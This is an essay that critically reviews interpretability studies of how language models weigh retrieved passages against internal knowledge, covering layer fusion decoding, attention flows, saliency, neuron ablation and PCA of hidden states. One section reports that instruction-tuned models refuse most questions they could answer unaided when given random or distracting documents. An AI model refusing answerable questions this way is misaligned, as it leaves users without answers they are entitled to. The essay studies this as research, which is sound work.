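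The formula also shows when fusion leaves the top token unchanged. If layer $i$ gives every token the same probability, the final prediction stays the same. If layer $i$ has the same top token as the final layer, multiplication makes that token more probable but doesn't replace it. A badly chosen layer can therefore be harmless if it spreads probability almost evenly across tokens rather than concentrating it on a wrong one.

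LFD also filters out unlikely tokens before it combines the readings. Chuang and colleagues' version of this filter keeps a token if its final-layer probability is at least 0.1 times that of the top token. The formula in *LFD* instead tests the token's log-probability at layer $i$. Its threshold is either 0.1 times the largest final-layer log-probability or the $s$-th largest, whichever is smaller. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by 0.1 raises it, for example from −2 to −0.2. The $s$-th largest is therefore always smaller, and the factor of 0.1 has no effect. This is probably a slip in the notation, but anyone who followed the formula would build a different filter from the one Chuang and colleagues use.

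### How much the choice of layer matters

Sun and colleagues compared LFD with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with a control that fuses a random layer. They used Natural Questions and three other test sets. RGB tests how well models use retrieved text, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require several documents. Every prompt included the documents needed for the answer. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent for greedy decoding, a random layer and the layer LFD selects, in that order.

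| Model | Natural Questions | RGB | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.45 / 59.28 / 59.49 | 89.00 / 89.00 / 90.67 | 42.37 / 43.13 / 45.28 | 29.04 / 29.78 / 31.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.30 / 62.70 / 63.57 | 89.00 / 91.33 / 93.67 | 58.84 / 60.09 / 60.79 | 53.85 / 55.41 / 56.80 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.50 / 48.58 / 54.12 | 82.33 / 67.00 / 82.67 | 38.83 / 37.57 / 45.33 | 26.09 / 34.03 / 42.85 |
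| Qwen3-8B | 73.18 / 73.57 / 73.80 | 95.71 / 95.67 / 96.00 | 67.59 / 69.70 / 70.16 | 62.50 / 62.89 / 63.01 |

The chosen layer beats greedy decoding in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. DeepSeek-7B's RGB scores are consistent with a test of 300 questions, so LFD's gain there would be a single question. On Natural Questions, adding twelve irrelevant documents helped Llama-2 more than LFD did, raising its greedy decoding score to 63.83%. Adding them lowered Mistral-7B's score to 58.14% and Qwen3-8B's to 71.33%.

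For Llama-2 on Natural Questions, using a random layer gives about 90% of LFD's gain, 1.83 points out of 2.04. This result is almost no evidence that the internal knowledge score finds a special layer. The chosen layer beats the random one by an average of 3.1 points, but most of that lead comes from DeepSeek-7B. Without that model, the average lead is 1.0 point, and for Qwen3-8B alone the lead is 0.3 points.

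Choosing a layer at random lowers DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on RGB by 15.33 points, so a bad layer can do real damage. The damage seems to come from the early half of the network. Restricting LFD to layers 0 to 14 reduced accuracy on RGB to 50.00%, while layers 15 to 29 gave 82.67%. The random control's 67.00% is close to the midpoint of these two results, which suggests that it drew layers from the whole network. If so, the control mainly tests whether late layers are better than early ones. A fairer test of the layer-selection score would choose at random from the second half only.

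Fixed layers give a better idea of where the useful readings are. When Sun and colleagues fused the same layer for every token in Llama-2, layers 24 to 26 worked best on Natural Questions and layer 22 on HotpotQA. LFD's choices on Natural Questions cluster around layer 26, but LFD scored 1.8% below the best fixed layer there and 0.2% below on HotpotQA. If the 1.8% is in percentage points, the best fixed layer gained about 3.8 points over greedy decoding, nearly twice as much as LFD. Part of this advantage may be luck, because choosing the best of many layers by test score usually overstates how much that layer helps.

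The exact layer may therefore matter more than the random control suggests, but the best layer varies with the questions. Layers 22 to 26 all come shortly after attention to the answer peaks. By then, the last position could already contain a copy of the answer that the logit lens can read. This would explain the gains whether the later layers were replacing the answer with internal knowledge or just choosing a different phrase from the passage.

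Research on decoding without retrieval also suggests that how much the choice of layer matters depends on the model. DoLa (Chuang and colleagues) subtracts an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final ones, whereas LFD adds them. Chuang and colleagues found that choosing the earlier layer at random was worse than ordinary decoding. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) compares DoLa's selection rule with three attention-based rules on a test of common misconceptions. The four rules were within 0.2 points of one another on each of the test's three scores for Mistral-7B, but differed by up to 7.7 points for the original LLaMA-7B.

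On Natural Questions, Llama-2 scored 58.09% with DoLa, also slightly above greedy decoding. Adding an earlier layer (LFD) and subtracting one (DoLa) both helped a little here, so a small gain from LFD is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The two methods differed more on HotpotQA, where Llama-2 scored 39.95% with DoLa and 45.28% with LFD.

Some of LFD's gains may come from longer answers, because the scoring method counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Asked which studio Riot Games had acquired, Llama-2 with greedy decoding answered "Riot Sydney", the studio's new name. With LFD, it copied most of a sentence from the passage, which included both the new name and the old one, "Wargaming Sydney". The reference answer was the old name, so only the longer answer counted as correct. Sun and colleagues do not report answer lengths, which would help distinguish better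 use of the passage from more copying.

In the same example, the wrong answer also came from the passage. When the model was asked which battle won Texas its independence, greedy decoding produced "18 minutes", the length of the battle according to the passage. In both cases the model took the wrong phrase from the passage. A third example fits the theory better. Asked to name the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films, the model listed characters such as Captain Jack Sparrow, whom the quoted part of the passage doesn't mention. One could test how often internal knowledge is to blame by giving the model each question without a passage and checking whether it produces the same wrong answer.

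## Tracing the answer from the passage through the question to the output

Sun and colleagues compared their two runs only at the last position, so the comparison doesn't show whether the answer came directly from the passage or through the question. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to trace both routes in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They concluded that the answer passes through four stages and competes with the model's internal knowledge in the last one.

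The study tested base versions of five models, from Qwen-2.5-1.5B to LLaMA-3-70B, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Each prompt contained one Wikipedia passage. A *gold passage* contains the correct answer, and these passages were meant to overlap little with the answer the model gives on its own. A *fake passage* is the same text with a wrong answer swapped in, such as "Toronto is the capital of Australia."

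### Which way the attention runs

Wang and colleagues divide the prompt into four parts: the answer tokens in the passage, the rest of the passage, the question, and the *answer prompt*, which is the text at the end that tells the model to answer. In the Canberra example these are position 1, positions 2 to 7, positions 8 to 14 and positions 15 to 17, if "The capital is" stands in for the answer prompt. A *flow* is the total attention between the answer tokens and one of the other parts, summed over the heads in a layer:

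$$F_l(K \to Y) = \sum_h \sum_{i \in Y} \sum_{j \in K} A_{h,l}(i,j)$$

$A_{h,l}(i,j)$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. $K$ is the set of answer tokens, and $Y$ is the rest of the passage, the question or the answer prompt.

The formula in the paper swaps the two sets, so that the answer tokens attend to the answer prompt. But "Canberra" cannot attend to an answer prompt that comes after it, so that flow would be zero in every layer. The published curves must instead measure the answer prompt's attention to the answer, which moves information from the answer to the answer prompt.

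Information can flow from the passage to the question only if the question comes after the passage. Wang and colleagues don't print their prompt, but an earlier study from much the same group, *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023), puts the passages first. The order was therefore very likely passage, question, answer prompt, which leaves both routes open. The flow within the passage remains ambiguous, because passage tokens can lie on both sides of the answer and Wang and colleagues describe this flow in both directions.

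A flow is a sum, so it also depends on how many tokens each part contains. If each of the seven question tokens puts 0.05 of its weight on "Canberra" in some head, the flow to the question is 0.35. If each of the three answer-prompt tokens puts 0.10 on it, the flow to the answer prompt is only 0.30, even though each of its tokens puts twice as much weight on the city. The shape of a curve is therefore more informative than its height relative to the other curves.

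### The four stages

| Stage | Attention to the answer tokens | Interpretation by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | strong within the passage in the early layers, then declining | the model works out what the passage says |
| Elicitation | rising from the question | the answer shapes the question's hidden states |
| Expression | rising from the answer prompt, starting about a quarter of the way up | the answer begins to influence the output |
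| Contestation | falling from the answer prompt in the last quarter of the layers | internal knowledge competes with the passage |

LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers, so the one-quarter and three-quarter points are at layers 8 and 24. Attention to the answer therefore starts to fall about where Xu and colleagues saw attention to whole passages fall in LLaMA-2-7B, which is also where their three-stage account places fusion. Wang and colleagues allow for transitional layers between stages. They plot curves for LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3-70B and report similar trends in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

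The names of the first three stages are reasonable guesses from the curves. The name "contestation" is less well supported, because none of the flows measures internal knowledge and the late fall is also consistent with a model that had already copied "Canberra".

The fake passages partly test whether competition from internal knowledge drives attention away from the answer. If it does, attention should fall more when the passage contradicts what the model knows. The curves for gold and fake passages were largely the same. The selection was supposed to ensure that the gold passages contradicted the model too, in which case the similarity would mean little. But in a later experiment in the same paper, LLaMA-3-8B answered 58.62% of the TriviaQA questions exactly right without a passage. If the attention curves come from the same questions, many of the gold passages agreed with the model, and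 the similarity counts against competition as the explanation. Separate curves for gold passages that agree with the model's own answer and those that don't would be a cleaner test.

### Does high saliency mean competition?

To support the four stages, Wang and colleagues turn to *saliency*, which estimates how much each attention weight matters to the output. They took the method from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt. It multiplies each weight by a derivative:

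$$S_l(i,j) = \sum_h \left| A_{h,l}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)} \right|$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a target answer. Suppose a weight is 0.2 and the derivative is −1.5. The saliency is 0.3, and removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.3, which multiplies the answer's probability by 0.74. (The 2025 paper transposes the matrix of weights but not the matrix of derivatives, which would pair each weight with the derivative for the opposite direction. The original formula has no transpose, so this is probably a slip.)

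In LLaMA-3-8B, the saliency of the flow from the answer to the answer prompt rises during the expression stage and stays high in the last quarter of the layers, where attention falls. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model tends to strengthen the flow while internal knowledge weakens it.

The attention and saliency curves can diverge without any competition. If the attention weight drops from 0.2 to 0.1 in a later layer and the derivative goes from −1.5 to −4, saliency rises from 0.3 to 0.4 because each unit of attention has more effect on the output. Saliency also doesn't show whether more attention would make the answer more or less likely, because the absolute value removes the sign. At a weight of 0.2, a derivative of +1.5 would also give a saliency of 0.3, but more attention would then make the answer less likely.

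High late saliency also occurs in tasks where no passage contradicts a remembered fact. *Label Words are Anchors* gave GPT2-XL one worked example per class in tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Saliency from the label words ("Positive", "Negative") to the last position was low in the early layers and dominant in the deep ones. Part of this pattern follows from the design of the network. If the loss covers only the answer, nothing after the last layer uses the hidden states of the question, so the saliency of any attention from the question must fall to zero by that layer, regardless of what the model computes.

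*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* gives further reason to doubt the inference. It traced named entities through the layers and found that knowledge from the passage and knowledge from the weights travel through distinct sets of attention heads, with competition for attention only within each type. Attention weights sum to one within a single head, so a head that carries internal knowledge cannot reduce the attention another head gives to the passage. Internal knowledge could still outweigh the passage at the output, but that would not explain why attention to the answer falls.

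The saliency result is more useful as evidence about late reading. If it is right, the answer prompt's remaining attention to "Canberra" still affects the output in the last quarter of the layers, which makes it less likely that the model has copied everything it needs by then. But saliency is only an estimate. *AtP* (2024) explains that gradient scores replace the network with a straight-line approximation and can miss real effects. These errors are especially common for queries and keys, because the softmax can be nearly flat at its extremes. Saliency avoids that error by taking derivatives at the attention weights, after the softmax, but it still approximates everything that follows.

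### Blocking the link between the answer and the question

Wang and colleagues also varied the passage's relevance to the question, using gold passages, top-ranked search results that lack the correct answer, weaker search results, and random passages. As relevance fell, all three flows became weaker and more alike, and the flow to the question dropped noticeably in the elicitation stage. They suspected that the model judges the passage's relevance at that stage.

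To test this, they stopped the question from attending to the answer tokens in one stage at a time, and computed

$$d = p(a \mid \text{normal attention}) - p(a \mid \text{question blocked from the answer tokens})$$

where $a$ is the answer that the model gives with the passage in its prompt, which they treat as external knowledge.

The paper describes $d$ in three incompatible ways. In the equation, a positive $d$ means that blocking made the passage's answer less likely. In the figure caption, $d$ is a decrease in the probability of *internal* knowledge, and in the main text it is an *increase* in the expression of external knowledge. The equation is the best guide. It matches the word "decrease" in the caption, where "internal" is probably a mistake for "external". It also fits the idea of elicitation, because if blocking had made the passage's answer more likely, the question would normally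 be suppressing that answer rather than eliciting it. The main text may just mean that $d$ itself increased.

On this reading, blocking in the elicitation stage lowered the answer's probability more when the passage was more relevant. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the question matters as a route, because it comes from an intervention. It is weaker evidence for a relevance judgement, because $d$ can be larger just because the original probability was higher. If blocking lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.60 with a relevant passage and from 0.08 to 0.04 with an irrelevant one, $d$ would be 0.20 and 0.04, even though the answer lost only a quarter of its probability in the first case and half in the second. Dividing $d$ by the original probability would correct for this. With an irrelevant passage, the model's answer may also come from its own weights and not appear in the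 passage, which leaves no answer tokens to block.

$d$ could underestimate the route's effect, because other tokens can relay information around a block, as in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. Here, "Australia" at position 6 could attend to "Canberra", and the question could then attend to "Australia".

### Does the question carry the answer or help to find it?

In the four-stage account, the answer enters the question's hidden states and then moves from there to the output. The copying experiments by He and colleagues on Qwen3-8B suggest that the question plays a different role. They stopped the last position from attending to a name in the prompt, but let the other tokens after the name attend to it as usual. If the question had stored the name, the model could have retrieved it from there. Instead, almost all of its outputs were wrong names or not names at all.

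The reverse block, on the tokens in between, made the model answer "George" instead of "Orwell". In two of the five prompt types, it also sharply reduced the last position's attention to the name in the late layers, and the model often failed. In one prompt, which listed "Nobel" with an apple, a mouse and a flute, the model answered "Mouse" when asked for the person's name. Returning the last position's attention to the name to its earlier level fixed almost all of these failures. So the question's attention to the name had mainly helped the last position find it. Restoring that attention in only layers 5 and 6, out of 36, substantially improved exact copying.

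If retrieval works in the same way, the city's name moves directly from position 1 to position 17, and blocking the question from attending to "Canberra" lowers the city's probability because position 17 no longer gets the information needed to locate the name. The elicitation stage would then help locate the answer.

He and colleagues found one exception. Adding a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", helped the model recover the name more often without direct attention to it, though it still usually failed. A wrong profession or the vague phrase "a human" helped little or not at all. Passages and questions in retrieval often describe the answer closely, so they may store somewhat more of it than these short prompts did.

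### Both answers through the logit lens

To get evidence about the late layers that doesn't depend on attention, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream and to the attention and feed-forward blocks. They read the scores of the internal answer and the passage's answer at each layer. Both answers began to appear in the residual stream in the middle layers, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation of the expression and contestation stages.

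However, both answers' scores can rise together. One answer's gain becomes the other's loss only when the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The internal answer's scores differed negligibly between gold, fake and randomly selected retrieved passages, which is evidence against competition inside the late layers, since competition would require the support for one answer to depend on the other. This suggests that the model's weights add about the same support for the internal answer whatever the passage contains, and that the model outputs the answer with the larger total score.

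When fake passages replaced gold ones, the feed-forward blocks' contribution to the passage's answer fell notably, while that of the attention blocks did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues infer that feed-forward blocks check whether the passage is correct, but ordinary recall could produce the same result. The gold passage's answer is "Canberra", which the weights already associate with Australia, so the feed-forward blocks might support it even without a passage. They would add less support for "Toronto", the fake passage's answer.

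Measuring the blocks' support for both "Canberra" and "Toronto" with each passage would separate the two explanations. If the blocks only recall stored knowledge, their support for each city should stay the same when the passage changes. If they check the passage, they should lower the score of "Toronto" or raise that of "Canberra" when the passage says "Toronto".

The lens readings of single blocks may also overstate a block's influence. Wang and colleagues describe applying the lens to each block's own update. If they normalised each update separately, the readings would not reflect the update's length, so updates of (0.1, 0.2) and (5, 10) would get the same scores. A block that hardly changed the hidden state could then appear as influential as one that decided the answer.

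### Switching off "internal" and "external" neurons

The last experiment intervenes in the feed-forward blocks. A *neuron* is one of the intermediate values that a block computes before its output, and it counts as active when its gate value is above zero. Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that are active mostly with a gold passage or mostly without one. They adapted a measure from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), which used it to find neurons that respond to one or two languages.

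Their version, *knowledge activation probability entropy* (KAPE), takes how often a neuron is active in each condition and rescales the two rates to sum to one:

$$\mathrm{KAPE} = -\big(p_{\text{int}} \ln p_{\text{int}} + p_{\text{ext}} \ln p_{\text{ext}}\big)$$

A neuron that is active 5% of the time without a passage and 45% of the time with one has rescaled values of 0.1 and 0.9 and a KAPE of about 0.33. Equal rates would give the maximum, $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Rates of 0.1% and 0.9% would also give 0.33, so a separate threshold removes neurons that are rarely active in either condition. Wang and colleagues used only Natural Questions to select an "internal" and an "external" group from the 1% of neurons with the lowest KAPE, then set each group to zero on all three question sets.

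These are the average exact-match scores for LLaMA-3-8B, in per cent. Without any passage, it scored 32.66.

| Passages | All neurons on | "Internal" neurons off | "External" neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 55.96 | 49.39 (−6.57) | 43.32 (−12.64) |
| Noisy | 16.75 | 13.31 (−3.44) | 18.05 (+1.30) |

Gold passages raised the model's score by 23.3 points over its unaided answers. Switching off the external neurons removed about 54% of that gain, nearly twice the loss from switching off the internal ones. With noisy passages, only switching off the internal neurons lowered the score. General damage to the network would not easily produce this reversal, so the two groups probably play different roles.

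The evidence for a shift towards internal knowledge is much less convincing. Noisy passages lowered the score by 15.9 points from 32.66, the score with no passage. If switching off the external neurons made the model fall back on its own knowledge, the score should have risen back towards 32.66. It rose by 1.30 points, or 8% of the loss.

Even this small gain is doubtful. The other LLaMA-3-8B scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on sets of 116, 174 and about 176 questions, so 1.30 points is roughly six answers. Two of the three scores behind the gain, 10.93% on Natural Questions and 6.43% on HotpotQA, match no whole number of answers on those sets. In the same row for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, exact match on TriviaQA is 15.44%, while the share of answers that contain the reference is 12.37%, which is impossible because every exact match also contains the reference. That row's three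 scores average 7.47, not the printed 8.80.

The losses with gold passages are more reliable, with about 64 fewer correct answers without the external neurons and 33 fewer without the internal ones. But Wang and colleagues did not switch off a random group of the same size for comparison, so part of each loss may come from switching off any neurons that are often active. The labels are also uncertain, because prompts with a gold passage are longer than those without and formatted differently. Some "external" neurons may respond to any long text, whether or not it contains an answer.

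The paper doesn't report which layers the neurons are in, so the result could come from reading in the middle layers as easily as from competition in the last ones. Switching off the same neurons one stage at a time, with a random group of equal size as a control, would show whether the last quarter of the network has a special role.

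## Comparing hidden states with and without retrieved documents

Comparing a model's hidden states with and without retrieved documents can reveal an effect of the retrieved text regardless of its route through the model. Samuel Yeh and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison made this comparison in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (released in February 2026, revised in April and published in July). They ran the same questions with no document and with documents of varying usefulness, then compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They concluded that late layers give increasingly more weight to the model's internal knowledge, which limits the effect of retrieved text.

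They tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, all much newer than LLaMA-2, on 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and StrategyQA. PopQA asks about little-known people and things, and StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

### Types of document, and easy and hard questions

For each question, a search system returned 20 chunks of 256 words, and GPT-5 sorted them into relevant and distracting documents. A *relevant* document contains the answer or directly supports part of it. A *distracting* document resembles the question but doesn't help answer it, and may mislead. A *random* document comes from the search results for a different question in the same set.

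In one example, the question is who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant document describes Jimi Hendrix doing so. The distracting document is a programme note that mentions the festival and the year but not Hendrix, and the random document is about film actors of 1961.

A question is *easy* for a model if the model answers it correctly with no document, and *hard* otherwise. On TriviaQA, 158 questions were easy for Llama4-17B and 42 were hard. Qwen3-Next-80B judged all the answers, including its own, but a human check of 50 judgements found only one disagreement.

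### Llama4's hidden states in two dimensions

A hidden state in Llama4-17B is a list of 5,120 numbers. To plot hidden states in two dimensions, Yeh and Li used *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. The plot shows only each point's position along these two directions.

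These are their findings for Llama4-17B, which has 48 layers, on TriviaQA:

| Layer | Position of the hidden states in the plot |
|---|---|
| 12 | All three document types overlap, far from the no-document states |
| 23 | Random documents form a separate cluster |
| 35 | Relevant and distracting documents are still mixed; after this layer, states with a relevant document move towards the no-document states |
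| 46 | States with a relevant document are close to the no-document states |

Yeh and Li infer that models easily detect when a document clearly does not match the question, but need more layers to tell relevant documents from distracting ones and never fully succeed. They attribute the late convergence to internal knowledge becoming more dominant. Because the base versions of Gemma and Llama4 also converge late, Yeh and Li regard this as a property of decoders rather than a result of instruction tuning. The pattern resembles what Sun and colleagues found in Llama-2, where similarity recovered in later layers after the answer was deleted.

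### Random documents and refusals

In the instruction-tuned models, a random document often moved the final hidden state further than a relevant document did, even though it contained nothing useful. The models were more likely to refuse to answer when the state had moved far. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, in that order, for Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA.

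| Document | Base, easy | Tuned, easy | Base, hard | Tuned, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 90.4 / 6.5 / 3.1 | 52.5 / 35.6 / 11.9 | 65.2 / 27.8 / 7.0 |
| Distracting | 79.5 / 15.8 / 4.7 | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 | 14.8 / 72.4 / 12.8 | 0.7 / 25.1 / 74.2 |
| Random | 89.4 / 6.8 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 | 15.6 / 65.4 / 19.0 | 0 / 1.9 / 98.1 |

With a random document in the prompt, the tuned model refused 97.6% of the questions it could answer unaided, while the base model refused 3.8%. The large shift in the hidden state was also mostly absent in the base model. The effect is weaker in some other cases. With a random document, tuned Llama4-17B refused 98.8% of its easy questions on PopQA but 58.8% on TriviaQA.

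The shift and the refusal are linked partly because of how the shift is measured. The final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next word, so a prompt that leads to "I cannot" has to end in a different state from one that leads to "Jimi". The instructions also matter, because refusing was the right response to a random document if the prompt told the model to answer from the documents. Yeh and Li print the prompts for their two judges but not the prompt for the answering model.

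Other experiments strengthen the evidence for the refusal effect. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured how often Qwen-2.5-7B refused questions it knew how to answer. The rate was zero without documents, 35.5% with ten irrelevant chunks, and zero again when one of the ten chunks supported the answer. With ten irrelevant chunks, further training to say "I don't know" to questions beyond the model's knowledge raised the rate to 67.8%, while further training on questions paired with supporting text lowered it to zero. These training effects fit the difference between base and tuned models in the table.

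In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) showed that shifting a model's hidden state can make it refuse to answer. They averaged the hidden states separately for questions that a passage answers and questions that it doesn't, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction in one layer of Llama-3-8B or Gemma-3-12B raised refusals to 95.2% on questions the passage answered. Subtracting it cut refusals to 19.4% on questions the passage did not answer. The most effective layers were near the middle of each network, which is also where random documents separate in Llama4.

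Here a change along one of thousands of directions determined whether the model answered at all. The direction of a shift can therefore matter more than its size, so a small shift does not necessarily mean little influence.

### Hard questions that the model answers with a document

Yeh and Li interpret the small shift from relevant documents differently for easy and hard questions. For easy questions, they suggest that the document confirms what the model already knows. They compared the probability each model assigned to its own answer with and without a relevant document, using questions it answered correctly both ways. The document raised this probability significantly in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set, but in none of the three that used Natural Questions.

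They interpret the small shift on hard questions as a sign that the document often fails to influence the model enough. But hard questions are, by definition, those a model gets wrong without a document. Given a relevant document, tuned Gemma answered 65.2% of its hard TriviaQA questions correctly, Llama4 62.8% and Qwen 64.5%. On PopQA, all three scored between 70% and 81%. If internal knowledge strongly dominated the late layers, the models should still have gotten most of these questions wrong.

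The base version of Gemma scored 52.5% on hard TriviaQA questions with a relevant document and 15.6% with a random one. A random document cannot have supplied many answers, so the model could probably have answered some of the "hard" questions without a relevant document. The difference of about 37 points seems to come from the relevant document's content.

The clearest evidence against using the plots to judge a document's influence comes from base Gemma on TriviaQA. Its projected states barely differ between document types, yet replacing a random document with a relevant one more than triples accuracy on hard questions. The hidden states that produce those answers must differ somewhere, at this position or a later one, but the difference isn't visible in the plot.

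Yeh and Li also point out that a relevant document sometimes produced more wrong answers than a distracting one. On hard TriviaQA questions, tuned Gemma answered wrongly 27.8% of the time with a relevant document and 25.1% with a distracting one, but it refused to answer 74.2% of the time with a distracting document. Of the answers it did attempt, 30% were wrong with a relevant document and 97% with a distracting one.

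With several documents in the prompt, accuracy could also change a lot while the hidden states barely shifted. Adding three distracting or random documents to a relevant one hardly moved the final states, and Yeh and Li concluded that one relevant document anchors them. But on hard Natural Questions, adding three distracting documents lowered Llama4's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.7%, while adding three random ones raised it slightly to 65.1%.

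They suggest that search systems can therefore return more documents with less filtering. When they gave the models all 20 search results instead of a single relevant document, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 9.4 points on the easy questions in Natural Questions but fell by 7 to 14 points on the hard ones, where retrieval matters most.

### What a two-dimensional projection discards

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that determine the answer. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The first depends on whether the model is about to refuse and has a variance of 100 across prompts. The second depends on the topic and has a variance of 25. The third is 1 when the state makes "Canberra" the more likely answer and −1 when it makes "Sydney" more likely, so its variance is 1 if both cases are equally common.

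A two-dimensional plot leaves out the third number, which accounts for only 0.8% of the total variance. Two runs that differ only in that number appear at the same point. But if the output matrix uses the third number as the score for "Canberra" and its negative as the score for "Sydney", the probability of "Canberra" is 0.88 in one run and 0.12 in the other.

A trained network can represent a feature its task requires in a way that explains little of the variance in its hidden states. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by a simple feature and by a complex one. Both classifications were equally part of its task, but in its last hidden layer the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports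 similar experiments in which the simple features always took up at least the first two principal components. When there was only one simple feature, the complex one appeared on the third component, which a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

Plots of different layers are also hard to compare. If Yeh and Li fitted PCA to each layer separately, as is usual, the axes at layer 46 differ from those at layer 35. A cluster of refusals that moves far away can then largely determine the axes and make everything else look close together. This can't fully explain the convergence, because it also appears in the base models, which rarely refuse.

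### How separable the states are

The April revision includes a numerical check in an appendix. Yeh and Li reduced the states to 16 dimensions with PCA, scaled each to length 1, and trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary. They report its accuracy on held-out states and those states' average distance from the boundary.

In the final layer, the probe still told no-document states from relevant-document states about 95% to 100% of the time. The information that the prompt contained a relevant document had therefore not disappeared. What shrank was the average distance from the boundary, here given for a middle layer and then for the final one:

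| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.54 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.73 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.40 |
| Llama4-17B | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.59 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.24 |

The distance falls in all twelve cases, so the convergence is not just an effect of plotting in two dimensions. But the average drop across the four question sets is 46% in Qwen, 38% in Gemma and only 14% in Llama4, the model Yeh and Li use to illustrate the convergence in the main text.

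This distance can fall sharply while the document's effect stays the same, just as cosine similarity can rise, because scaling every state to length 1 makes the distance depend on the size of that effect relative to all the other variation. Suppose the first number in a state is 1 with a document and −1 without one, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the question. Each scaled state is then 0.71 from the boundary. If a later layer triples the second number to 3 or −3 and leaves the first alone, the distance drops to 0.32 because the states now differ more between questions, although the gap between the two runs hasn't changed.

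Results from the same probe qualify two of the other findings. At an early layer, where the document types appear to overlap, the probe separated relevant from random documents in Llama4 with 62% to 70% accuracy, above the 50% expected from guessing. On StrategyQA, it detected whether distracting documents had been added to a relevant one with 98% accuracy in Gemma and 93% in Llama4, although Yeh and Li call the accuracy in this comparison low.

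### Other reasons for late convergence

Late hidden states may converge because the two runs are about to produce the same word. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) cites earlier findings that late layers increasingly specialise in predicting the next token. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, note that earlier research on refusals left out late layers because directions found there may merely reflect the output tokens.

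On TriviaQA, 79% of the questions were easy for Llama4, and it answered about 90% of those correctly with a relevant document. If the plot includes every question, Llama4 gave the same right answer in both runs for roughly 71% of them. For those questions, the final hidden states from the two runs should be close whether the answer came from the document, the weights or both.

The states can also converge when the answers differ, if both responses begin with the same word, such as "The". Yeh and Li measured the states only at the last token of the prompt and acknowledge that this leaves out the response tokens. The model can attend to the passage again when it generates the city's name.

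The wide gap in the earlier layers may not represent evidence from the document either. At layer 12, the states for all three document types overlap and are far from the no-document states, so most of that gap must come from something the document prompts share, such as greater length or a different format. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a similar effect in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Between 56% and 70% of the way through the layers, appending any text to a question moved its hidden states in a direction that did not help to identify correct answers. If late layers discard a signal that only marks the presence of a document, the states converge without losing anything the model needs for the answer.

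A fairer test of the takeover account would use only the hard questions that a model answers correctly with a document, and compare the runs with and without the document at the first token where their answers differ. The hidden states there must differ enough to produce different words, so it would be more useful to measure how each late layer changes the gap between the two answers' scores. If late layers shift the model toward its internal knowledge, they should shrink the lead of the document's answer, even when that answer still scores higher.

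## Blocking attention and restoring feed-forward outputs at the entity in the question

If the late layers weigh a passage against internal knowledge, that knowledge must first reach the last position. In a factual question, much of it comes through the tokens naming the *entity*, which is the person, place or thing the question is about (many papers call it the subject). In the Canberra example, the entity is "Australia", at position 13. Several groups have intervened at the entity's tokens, and the most recent experiments suggest that a passage can weaken the model's recall of a fact well before the last layers.

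### How a model recalls a fact without retrieved text

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that recall takes three steps.

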